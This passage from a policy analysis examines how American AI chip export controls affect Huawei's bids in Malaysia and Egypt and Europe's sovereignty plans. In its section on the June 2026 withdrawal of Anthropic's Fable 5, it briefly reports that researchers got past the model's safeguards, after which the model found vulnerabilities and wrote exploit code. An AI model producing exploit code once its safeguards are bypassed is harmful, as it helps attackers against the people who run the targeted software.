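Huawei is the main supplier of AI chips that buyers can get without American approval. *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent more than a year offering its Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. It seemed to come closer in August and September 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid for a government project in Egypt and that Malaysia was considering Ascend chips for another. Both countries need American licences to buy Nvidia's best chips, Malaysia since November 2026 and Egypt since October 2023. If distrust of American supply is leading buyers anywhere to order Chinese chips, it should show in countries like these.

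### Malaysia's government cloud

Malaysia had announced a deployment of Huawei chips once before, on 19 May 2025, when Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, said the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. Bloomberg reported that her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation. The trade ministry then described the project as a private company's initiative that the government had not endorsed, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The announcement had committed no money, so both it and its withdrawal are weak evidence of what Malaysia wanted.

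The second project is a "sovereign" AI cloud, meaning one under national control, to hold classified and personal data. The government set aside RM2 billion (about $490 million) for it in the 2026 budget. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*, a Bloomberg story from September 2026, reports that officials were seriously evaluating Huawei's 910C as the cloud's main chip. If they chose it, Malaysia's government would be the first foreign government known to have officially preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones.

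The main reason reported for considering Huawei's chips was Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's unease about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities access data on US companies' foreign servers (최, *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*). But the law applies to the companies that hold the data, and Nvidia does not hold what customers store on machines they have bought. The law therefore explains why Malaysia wanted a Malaysian operator but not why it considered Chinese chips, since a Malaysian operator running Nvidia chips in its own building would be about as safe from the CLOUD Act as one running Huawei's.

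A simpler explanation is that the government had reportedly chosen Telekom Malaysia to run the project, which already worked closely with Huawei on cloud services. Export controls may also have contributed. Malaysia had faced a cap in January 2025 and a reported draft rule aimed at it and Thailand that July, though neither is among the reported reasons. The licence requirement of November 2026 came too late to have caused the interest in Huawei.

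American officials objected strongly. The State Department warned that authoritarian governments could manipulate or disrupt untrustworthy suppliers, and US officials worried about Malaysia processing other governments' secrets on Huawei equipment. Malaysian security officials planned to visit Washington for talks, and their government was considering a different form of tender that would let Nvidia and other American companies bid more directly.

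On 18 November, two days after BIS announced the licence requirement, Anwar and President Trump announced that they would cooperate on the cloud. Washington intends to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical help and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). The financing would cover about a tenth of the project's budget.

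The two governments describe the agreement differently. The White House said that an American consortium would build the cloud but did not name the consortium, according to The Next Web's *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator mentioned only "potential" American participation, subject to Malaysian procurement rules and further agreements, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. By Malaysia's account, the government has not yet chosen a supplier and Huawei could still win some of the work.

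Anwar has avoided choosing sides more generally. In an interview a week after the licence rule, he called Beijing easier to deal with than Washington and said Malaysia would enforce American conditions on chips but would not block Chinese data centres (The Rakyat Post's *Anwar* (2026)). Malaysia has joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, and Anwar is also open to joining the American-led Pax Silica. Malaysia's interest in Huawei helped to bring an offer of American money before the country had bought any Chinese chips, so some of that interest may have been a bargaining tactic.

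### Egypt's tender

Huawei's Egyptian bid was more specific. The company offered 1,408 chips from its new Ascend 950 series for training models and another 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. It promised to finish the build in 12 months.

The data centres Huawei proposed for Egypt were for military and surveillance work, according to 최, in *中화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*. Huawei's partner was iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions. They proposed systems that would recognise people and vehicles using Egypt's population database, and their presentation carried the emblem of China's Ministry of Public Security. The security purpose makes the bid hard to interpret as evidence about trust in American chips. A government worried that its access to those chips could be interrupted should replace them in security work first. But an American supplier might have struggled to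 offer the same system, because Washington cites mass surveillance as a reason for its chip controls.

The State Department approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. By late September there was no public sign that the three had agreed or that Egypt had received a formal American offer, according to elDiarioAR's *El frente secreto de la IA*. China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo at the start of September and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi to expand cooperation on AI, but they signed no concrete agreement. The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an unnamed group of American data-centre developers.

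On 9 September the minister announced a data centre using Nvidia technology. Vodafone's business arm will build it with the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, Nvidia's main partner in Africa. Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026) puts its planned size at 200 megawatts, starting with 20 megawatts for $200 million over three years. The project seems separate from the tender, for which Egypt does not appear to have announced a winner.

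Vodafone Egypt and Cassava also opened a smaller facility in September that rents out Nvidia chips to Egyptian companies and government bodies. iAfrica's *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory* describes Egypt's use of many suppliers as a hedge. The government was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on training and computing, but iAfrica's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* reports no signature, sum or hardware commitment.

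The Nvidia plans deserve some scepticism too. Four large announced projects would raise Egypt's data-centre capacity to 400–500 megawatts, but investors have committed to only about 20 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *A consortium is forming to take an equity stake* (2026). An Egyptian developer quoted there says a 20-megawatt AI data centre costs $600 million or more. That is three times the announced cost of the Nvidia project's first phase, so the announced figure probably excludes most of the chips.

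Financing may decide Egypt's tender. theCUBE Research calls it the decisive factor because Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad, its IMF programme ends in December, and it has doubled its currency swap line with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the Suez Canal has lost over 60% of its revenue because of the region's wars. A Chinese loan could therefore win the contract for Huawei even if Egypt completely trusted American supply. Carnegie also finds that neither Egypt nor China wants an exclusive relationship, which fits Egypt's habit of buying from many suppliers.

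### Two laws that pull in opposite directions

The American warning of May 2025 applied even to chips that no American company handles. It rests on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids anyone to buy, use, move or service an item knowing that it was made or supplied in breach of the export rules. Huawei is on the Entity List, and a factory that uses certain American tools or software needs a licence to make advanced chips for it. BIS presumes that nobody obtained one for the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company that runs those chips in Malaysia after reading the guidance therefore risks breaking US law, even if it paid for them in ringgit.

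The guidance does not name the newer 950, and Serrari Group cautions against extending the presumption to it automatically. The same reasoning would apply if the 950's factory used American tools without a licence. Egypt could also receive 910Bs, which BIS does name, for part of its order.

Following the guidance also carries risk under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as the Chinese commerce ministry warned within days. Telekom Malaysia could be liable in China, where it may have suppliers or assets, if it rejected Huawei because of the BIS guidance, and in the United States if it bought the 910C. Its safest course under both laws would be to choose on price and performance and say so. A person familiar with the Malaysian government's discussions described any decision as "purely commercial". That may be true, but a cautious buyer would say the same whatever its reasons.

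Neither threat had led to a publicly known penalty against a foreign Ascend user by early December. The American threat probably matters more to a buyer who also wants Nvidia chips, because BIS can refuse the next licence without taking anyone to court.

This changes the calculation for hedging. In the earlier invented example, a company moved its most sensitive tenth of computing to another supplier at an extra cost of $30 million. That reduced its risk on $400 million of possible losses by 10 percentage points, a benefit of $40 million, so the move was worth $10 million overall. Now suppose that buying Huawei chips makes an American cut-off 2 points more likely for the other nine tenths, where $600 million is at stake. The added risk costs

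0.02 × $600 million = $12 million,

which is more than the hedge gained. A warning that BIS rarely enforces can therefore keep a company from hedging, provided the company still depends mainly on American chips. But it also gives the buyer a fresh reason to dislike that dependence.

### How Huawei's chips compare

Published chip comparisons can mislead because manufacturers count operations in different ways. Nvidia's H200 and the Ascend 960DT, which Huawei plans for 2027, are about equally fast at 8-bit operations by the measure BIS uses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the H200 as twice as fast, at 4,000 trillion operations per second, but the H200 reaches that rate only when half the numbers are zeros that it can skip. BIS counts the ordinary rate, which is half as high.

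The table uses TPP for every chip. Huawei's figures for 2027 and 2028 are plans, and its figures for the 910C come from the roadmap it presented in 2025.

| Chip | Release | TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 12,800 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
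| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 140,000 | 8.8 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 16,000 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028 | 56,000 | 3.5 | 14.4 |

Huawei's chips are about three years behind Nvidia's. The 960DT should match the H200's computing speed a little over three years after the H200 came out, and the 970 should come close to the B300's after a similar interval. The 950DT computes more slowly than the 910C, which it is supposed to improve on, but it has faster memory and faster links between chips, which help when many chips run one large model.

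Egypt's full order of 2,008 chips would come to about 16 million TPP if all of them were 950s, or

2,008 × 8,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,000 H100s.

The order that alarmed the State Department was well below the 1,700 H100s a year that an Egyptian agency could have bought from Nvidia under the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception.

Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its planned Atlas systems link up to 15,488 Ascend 960s, whereas Nvidia's racks link 72 chips. But Tom's Hardware expects these systems to do far less work per watt than Nvidia's. That is a bigger problem for Egypt, which already has an energy deficit, than for China, which can build more power stations.

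Software is another drawback of choosing Huawei. The company had 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips in September, by its own count, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia claims millions of registered developers, and although registration is a looser measure, the gap is still very large. A ministry in Cairo would find it much easier to hire people who know Nvidia's CUDA software than people who know CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

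DeepSeek has already adapted its models to Ascend, so a government that only wants to run one of them can avoid much of that work. Training its own model, as Egypt would on its 1,408-chip cloud, requires more engineering. DeepSeek's switch is a limited endorsement of Ascend, because the company could not get fresh supplies of advanced American chips, as ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative* (2026) points out. Malaysia and Egypt can still apply for those chips.

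### Too few chips, and a cloud service abroad

In September 2026 Eric Xu, then one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company did not "have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China". He said it had no plan for a full international expansion but supplied limited volumes to some countries where demand was particularly strong. He did not name the countries. But on 30 November Huawei opened a cloud service running on Ascend 950 chips to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

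Huawei needs far fewer chips to rent out computing than to sell hardware, because many customers can share one cluster. It can also give the capacity back to Chinese users when foreign demand is low. Renting lets a developer in São Paulo learn CANN, Huawei's software for programming its Ascend chips, without buying a server, and that developer may later ask an employer for Ascend chips. Huawei has published no figure for the capacity it has set aside, so the rental service might be large or little more than a demonstration.

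Huawei Cloud's chief executive had announced the timetable for the launch in September, before the American rule on remote access existed. The launch was therefore probably not a response to the rule, though it came 11 days after the rule took effect. In June the head of Huawei Cloud's Latin American business was already studying whether to offer Ascend chips there, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

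The service is of little use to governments like Malaysia's, which want sensitive data kept in the country and under their own control. Huawei could also withdraw it quickly if it needed the chips in China. The service suits a company that wants an inexpensive, easily reversed way to test its software on Ascend in case American supply becomes harder to get.

Huawei has to choose which orders to fill from governments that want their own hardware. In 2025 it offered foreign buyers only its second-best chips because it was making too few 910Cs. It can now offer Egypt the 950, but DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's most powerful chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the Russian news agency Prime, which cites Bloomberg. That is 80 times the Egyptian order. Huawei could supply Egypt without noticeably affecting its Chinese customers, but not a hundred governments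 with similar orders.

### Why Nvidia's sales hide small losses

Nvidia's revenue growth is weak evidence that foreign buyers trust American chips, because losing orders the size of Malaysia's or Egypt's would barely affect it. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If Malaysia spent its entire RM2 billion on Huawei equipment, Nvidia would lose at most $490 million, or 0.4% of one quarter's revenue. At $25,000 per H100, the Egyptian order is worth about $25 million, or 0.02%.

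The chip shortage also hides larger losses. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and its customers want 130. If 20 customers who each wanted one chip left for Huawei, Nvidia would still sell all 100, because the remaining customers would want 110. Its sales would be limited by how many chips its suppliers could make, so lost trust would not show up in them until supply caught up with demand.

Huawei has almost no share of the accelerator market outside China, but this is also weak evidence of low demand because the company has had almost no chips to sell there.

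Strong demand and hedging coexist in Malaysia. Contracts to build data centres there reached a record RM18.2 billion in 2026, according to The Business Times, nine times the budget of the government cloud. American cloud companies are the main clients of several large builders. In the same year, the government considered Huawei for its most sensitive data. This fits the switching rule, which predicts that a buyer with moderate doubts will move a small, sensitive share away from American suppliers but still buy mainly American.

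### Is China a more reliable supplier?

A buyer who leaves American suppliers because of political risk gains little if Chinese supply carries the same risk. Beijing has already used its rare earth exports as a bargaining tool with Washington. On 1 December 2026 TechNode reported new Chinese export controls on certain robots.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models overseas, but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology already published in open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register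 in advance.

The draft probably would not stop Huawei from selling a chip to Egypt. But a government data centre also needs cluster software, help from engineers and perhaps a Chinese model installed on site, and some of those might need Beijing's permission. An Egyptian ministry would then depend on Chinese licences instead of American ones. It would also rely on a company that is short of chips and whose government wants domestic developers served first.

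China has an advantage as a supplier to Malaysia and Egypt because it has no record of refusing them AI chips. But it has hardly sold them any, so its reliability is untested. Buying from both the United States and China still reduces risk if the two are unlikely to cut off the same customer at the same time, and Egypt and Malaysia appear to be counting on this.

### Two forecasts for 2027 and 2028

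ITIF argued in January 2025 that countries forced to choose might prefer whichever supplier was not threatening to cut them off. Nvidia has made a similar case for years, adding that each sale it loses brings Huawei revenue and developers that help Huawei improve. If this view is right, Huawei should win several foreign government contracts in 2027. It should then win repeat orders and private buyers in 2028, as more programmers learn Huawei's CANN software and customers find it expensive to switch back.

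David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, and writers at the online publication AI Frontiers reply that Huawei has too few chips to take the markets Nvidia might lose. If they are right, Huawei's exports in 2027 will be small and chosen for publicity, and most buyers refused an American licence will wait, rent from an American cloud company or go without.

The evidence up to December 2026 favours the second argument. Huawei's bids have produced no confirmed sale, and its chairman blames a lack of capacity. The company expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue for all of 2026, roughly a tenth of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter. Even if Huawei stopped serving China, it could replace only a small part of Nvidia's foreign business.

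However, a chip shortage limits Huawei's total exports much more than it limits any one contract. Five per cent of that $12 billion is $600 million, enough to cover the whole budget of Malaysia's government cloud. Huawei could win a few prominent government projects in 2027 while still short of chips, and both sides would cite that outcome as evidence that they were right.

The supply argument also weakens with time. If Chinese chip production exceeds domestic demand in 2028, as Bernstein forecasts, Huawei will have spare chips and a strong reason to sell them abroad, and the distrust of American hardware that has built up since 2025 could quickly turn into orders. If production falls short, exports will probably stay small whatever foreign buyers think of Washington.

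ITIF and Nvidia may be right about foreign buyers but wrong about what funds Huawei's progress. Huawei's revenue comes overwhelmingly from China, where the government now keeps most American chips out. Selling more freely to Malaysia or Egypt might keep Nvidia's customers there, but it would do little to slow Huawei's development.

The contracts in Malaysia and Egypt will be useful evidence when they come, but Huawei or Beijing may subsidise a first order as a showcase. A second order from the same government, at full price and when Nvidia can also deliver, would be much stronger evidence that the buyer had switched to Huawei.

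## Europe's sovereignty plans and the June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models

Rented computing is easier to cut off than chips a buyer owns, and European companies and governments rent most of their cloud computing from American firms. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls on two AI models, showing these customers how fast a rented service could stop. Nine days earlier, the European Commission had proposed laws to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

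### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Germany, Japan and India, had access to Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. They worked in critical sectors such as energy, water and health.

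On the evening of 12 June, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

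Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German engineer working in Boston. Customers who used the models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier, not on the platforms or their customers. A European cloud company reselling Fable 5 could not have kept it available either.

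Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two new legal steps: Commerce treated an AI model as a controlled technology, and use of the model over the internet as an export. The second step contradicted BIS's earlier advice on remote access from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which was still on its website. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The November rule on rented chips is more cautious because it regulates shipments. The reasoning in the June letter could apply to almost any American cloud service with foreign users.

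Anthropic also disputed the security case. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, foreign attackers could get elsewhere anything the order denied them.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its foreign Mythos partners, so a French water company that used Mythos 5 to look for security holes would have waited at least four days longer than the first American users.

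When the service returned, Anthropic had added a filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models and, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), agreed to coordinate its release procedures with officials. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited the rollout of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. European customers may now have to wait for new American models until developers and officials in Washington agree on their release.

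### How allies and customers responded

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the withdrawal. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access could suddenly disappear, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for France's own AI industry as insurance. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared Macron's worry about a unilateral cut-off.

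Several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Under the proposal, governments and national cybersecurity agencies would vet the organisations that wanted access, according to an unnamed diplomat cited in Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*. The summit ended without an agreement.

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers agreed on the danger but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute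 thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because statements count for less than budgets, and budgets for less than installed machines. Even the strongest item, Macron's, is only a promise of money. Some commentators went much further. IO+ wrote on the day access returned that the blackout had "permanently altered" how European companies see their digital supply chains, which nobody could have known by then. CEPA asserted that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted only that countries "may" turn to Chinese AI.

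### Losing a service and losing a delivery

The agency that administers the chip controls sent the letter to Anthropic under the same regulations, which showed that Washington was prepared to act overnight, without published criteria or an exemption for allies. A chip buyer in Hamburg therefore has some reason to raise its estimate of p, the chance that politics interrupts American supply. The loss L, however, depends on what the buyer rents and what it owns.

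| What the European buyer uses | What an American cut-off would stop | When the buyer would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| An American model over the internet | The model | The same day |
| Computing rented from an American cloud company | Everything running there | The same day |
| Nvidia chips in a European data centre, running a downloaded model | New chips, spare parts and perhaps software support | At the next order, repair or renewal |

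The buyer in the last row falls behind gradually. After a two-year cut-off, its machines would work as well as before, but the newest ones would be about 2.6 times as fast if Nvidia's best chips kept improving at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. That gap is a serious handicap for a company training large models, but a tax office that uses AI to sort letters might not notice it.

The June episode also gives little reason to expect a chip embargo on Europe. Commerce was reacting to one security report about two models. In November, BIS restricted five more countries, none of them in the EU.

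Insurance against losing a service can be fairly cheap for a whole country. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility for running published or licensed models at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a government pays $50 million for one that lasts five years, or $10 million a year, and that it can do 70% of the work of the American service. If the government expects a 20% chance each year of an interruption as long as June's, the facility pays for itself when

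0.2 × 19 days × 0.7 × daily loss > $10 million,

which means a daily loss above about $3.8 million. A government that relied on AI across its tax, health and police systems might lose that much. A single hospital probably wouldn't, so it would do better to share a facility than to build one.

The 70% is an assumption, and it would be too high for some work. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest published model, did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tests of exploiting software flaws. The best closed models did so in about 20 of them. An organisation that used Mythos 5 to find such flaws would have had a poor substitute.

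Europe has previously built an alternative to an American service that could be withdrawn. The United States long degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility led Europe to fund its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Europe also wanted a space industry, so its motives were mixed there too. The bigger difference between satellite navigation and AI is the cost of keeping up, because a navigation system stays useful for decades while the cost of training the most advanced AI models has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year.

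### The package of 3 June 2026

The Commission had delayed its package several times before publishing it, so the Anthropic order cannot have caused the package. The package's centrepiece is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The table combines summaries from Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* and Jahangir's *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (2026).

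| Level | What the provider must offer | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure located in the EU | Every public body, as a minimum |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | More sensitive services, after a risk assessment |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | More sensitive services, after a risk assessment |
| 4 | A transparent, controlled supply chain with no interference from outside the EU | The most critical services, including defence: about 1% of the total |

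The law firm William Fry writes on Mondaq that a provider's level would depend more on its ownership and home country than on its engineering. Amazon could presumably reach level 1 with a data centre in Frankfurt, but it probably could not reach level 3 while its parent is American. The law would allow limited exemptions.

As Jahangir describes it, Level 4 would effectively exclude cloud providers subject to foreign jurisdiction. If authorities applied the same test to hardware, no Nvidia chip would pass, and Europe's defence ministries would have almost no AI accelerators to choose from. The ministries will probably have to tolerate American chips inside European clouds.

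The second law, Chips Act 2.0, follows a 2023 act that committed about €52 billion of public and private money and aimed to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The share is still below 10%. The new act focuses on demand by connecting European chipmakers with European customers. In a declared shortage, the Commission could require manufacturers to fill certain orders first and would protect them from liability for breaking other contracts. This could help a hospital supplier waiting for chips from a factory in Dresden, but not a company waiting for Nvidia accelerators from Taiwan.

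Neither act is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states must first agree on the texts. The 2023 act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace the new acts would take effect around the start of 2028.

The main change after 12 June was in the argument for the package. William Fry thinks the withdrawal drew more attention to the sovereignty agenda than any official communication could have. An effect on policy would show in the negotiations, for instance if the Parliament raised the 1% share or extended the levels from cloud services to the AI models running on them. Extending the levels would matter more, because a cloud service that met every ownership test could still have lost Fable 5 in June.

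### American clouds and American chips

Three American companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) records that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The strictest level, level 4, would barely change this. If public bodies were Europe's only cloud customers, all their services were the same size, and every level 4 service now ran on an American cloud, moving all the level 4 services would reduce the American companies' market share by one percentage point. Businesses also buy cloud services, so the real loss would be smaller.

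The Commission therefore wants to expand European supply as well. It plans to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through zones where developers get permits within 12 months. It estimates the investment needed at €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for semiconductors and €100 billion for cloud and AI. It expects much of the money to come from private investors. For comparison, private investment in AI in the United States was $286 billion in 2025 alone.

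More data centres also mean more American chips. The EU wants four or five "gigafactories", AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced processors each, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it will have to import the processors. Nearly all are likely to come from Nvidia, which has a near-monopoly on AI chips in Europe according to ECFR's *Get over your X*, a paper from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations. If a gigafactory used Nvidia's B300, its computing power would be

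100,000 × 60,000 TPP = 6,000 million TPP,

or 7.6 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a country such as Poland. A return to that kind of rule could stop the project unless BIS approved its operator. Even five gigafactories together would hold fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American installation with some 550,000.

European companies are trying to design their own accelerators. Axelera AI in the Netherlands and VSORA in France have developed chips for running trained models, and the EU is funding the DARE project to develop processors and accelerators on the open RISC-V design. But European companies do only about 1% of the world's chip design, and ECFR finds that EU countries have no contract factories for the most advanced chips. VSORA relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. The leading design software comes from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. A sufficiently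 powerful French accelerator would therefore probably still fall under the foreign direct product rule.

Europe's one strong position in the supply chain is the Dutch company ASML, which leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips. American chip designers depend on these machines too, so the EU could in principle answer a US cut-off with one of its own. ECFR thinks European retaliation of any kind is unlikely while Europe depends on the United States for its defence.

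### Which fears come from the chip controls

Export controls on chips are a small part of what worries European officials. In its explanation of the cloud law, the Commission warns that foreign laws can compel foreign providers to hand over data and that decisions made abroad can interrupt their services. The first warning is widely understood to refer to the CLOUD Act, the US data-access law that also troubled Malaysia's prime minister.

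ECFR also cites sanctions and trade threats. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington sanctioned him. The Trump administration has used tariff threats and offers of tariff relief to push the EU to weaken its rules on technology companies. During talks over minerals, American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's Starlink satellite service. ECFR includes the 2025 chip caps among its examples too, but says they were aimed at China and hurt Europeans as a side effect.

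The three upper levels of the cloud law mainly concern who owns and controls the provider. They address data requests and sanctions but not chip controls, so they are much stronger evidence of distrust in American jurisdiction than of distrust in American hardware.

The chip law also has causes unrelated to US controls on AI chips. Shortages during the covid pandemic slowed European car production, and Fortune (2026) points to the 2025 power struggle over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, as a sign of how exposed Europe is. Two days before it published the package, the EU had even signalled that it would align itself with Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain agreement.

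Some European institutions had acted on their distrust before Anthropic withdrew the models. The Netherlands blocked an American attempt to buy Solvinity, the company that operates the Dutch digital identity system, and in the week of the package the European Parliament said it would replace Google with the French search engine Qwant as its default. Both choices involved some cost or inconvenience, so they are better evidence of distrust than the speeches at Évian. However, they concerned control of data and services rather than hardware, and the Parliament could run Qwant on Nvidia chips indefinitely.

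### The case for "just enough" independence

ECFR published its paper before the withdrawal and opened it with an imagined crisis. In the scenario, President Trump gives himself the power in November 2026 to shut off American digital services to foreign users, and the Commerce Department requires individual licences for advanced AI chips. Washington offers the EU an exemption if it drops its digital regulations, and orders for the gigafactories stall. The scenario was right about how suddenly a service could stop, but the real order came five months earlier than the imagined one and had nothing to do with European regulation. No licence requirement for chips sold to the EU has followed so far.

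The paper proposes less than its title suggests. It recommends that Europe build viable alternatives that compete alongside American suppliers, and use them first where failure would do the most harm, such as in public administration and defence. Schools, farms and hotels could keep their American services under this plan. Funding would go to the four fields where ECFR considers Europe weakest and most exposed: space, chips, cloud computing and AI. ECFR also wants European companies to run the cloud services used for sensitive public work, with purchase quotas so that those companies have a dependable customer.

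This is close to what the switching rule recommends, and the Commission's four levels follow the same logic. ECFR agrees with the most common objection, that owning every layer of technology would be ruinously expensive, and does not propose doing so.

It is harder to say whether the plans are feasible. Winearls argues that European replacements for American cloud services cannot arrive in time to matter in the current political cycle, and that an advanced chip factory takes five to seven years from planning to production. German spending on public cloud services is growing by 17% in 2026, and almost all of it goes to American companies. American providers also offer far more services than European ones, so a ministry that switches may have to use several suppliers instead of one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group quoted by CEPA, warns that the Commission's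 plan would confine users to a much more limited selection. The group represents companies that stand to lose contracts, but the drawback it describes is real. European campaigners, by contrast, complained that the plan was too timid.

ECFR's advice on chips fits its argument less well than the rest of its advice. It urges the EU to make more mainstream chips, of the kind carmakers use, and to train more chip designers. That would reduce dependence on China and might help European accelerators in ten years, but it would not replace any Nvidia processors in gigafactories.

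ECFR's target for AI computing has a similar problem. The gigafactories and France's data-centre plans together would give Europe about 2% of the world's AI computing by 2027, and ECFR wants 5% within five years and 10% within ten. If the world total grew fivefold while Europe's share rose from 2% to 5%, European capacity would have to grow 12.5 times. Most of the chips would have to come from Nvidia for years, so the plan would at first increase the EU's exposure to American export policy. ECFR accepts some of this and argues that Europeans don't need to own all of the infrastructure.

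## Proposals for controls that other buyers could rely on

Europe plans to spend heavily on its own data centres and clouds, partly because American suppliers could cut it off. If enough customers do the same, the United States loses influence as well as sales. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) analyses when a dominant country would do better to limit its power over its customers, which helps in judging the proposals for more dependable chip controls.

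### Why a dominant supplier might limit itself

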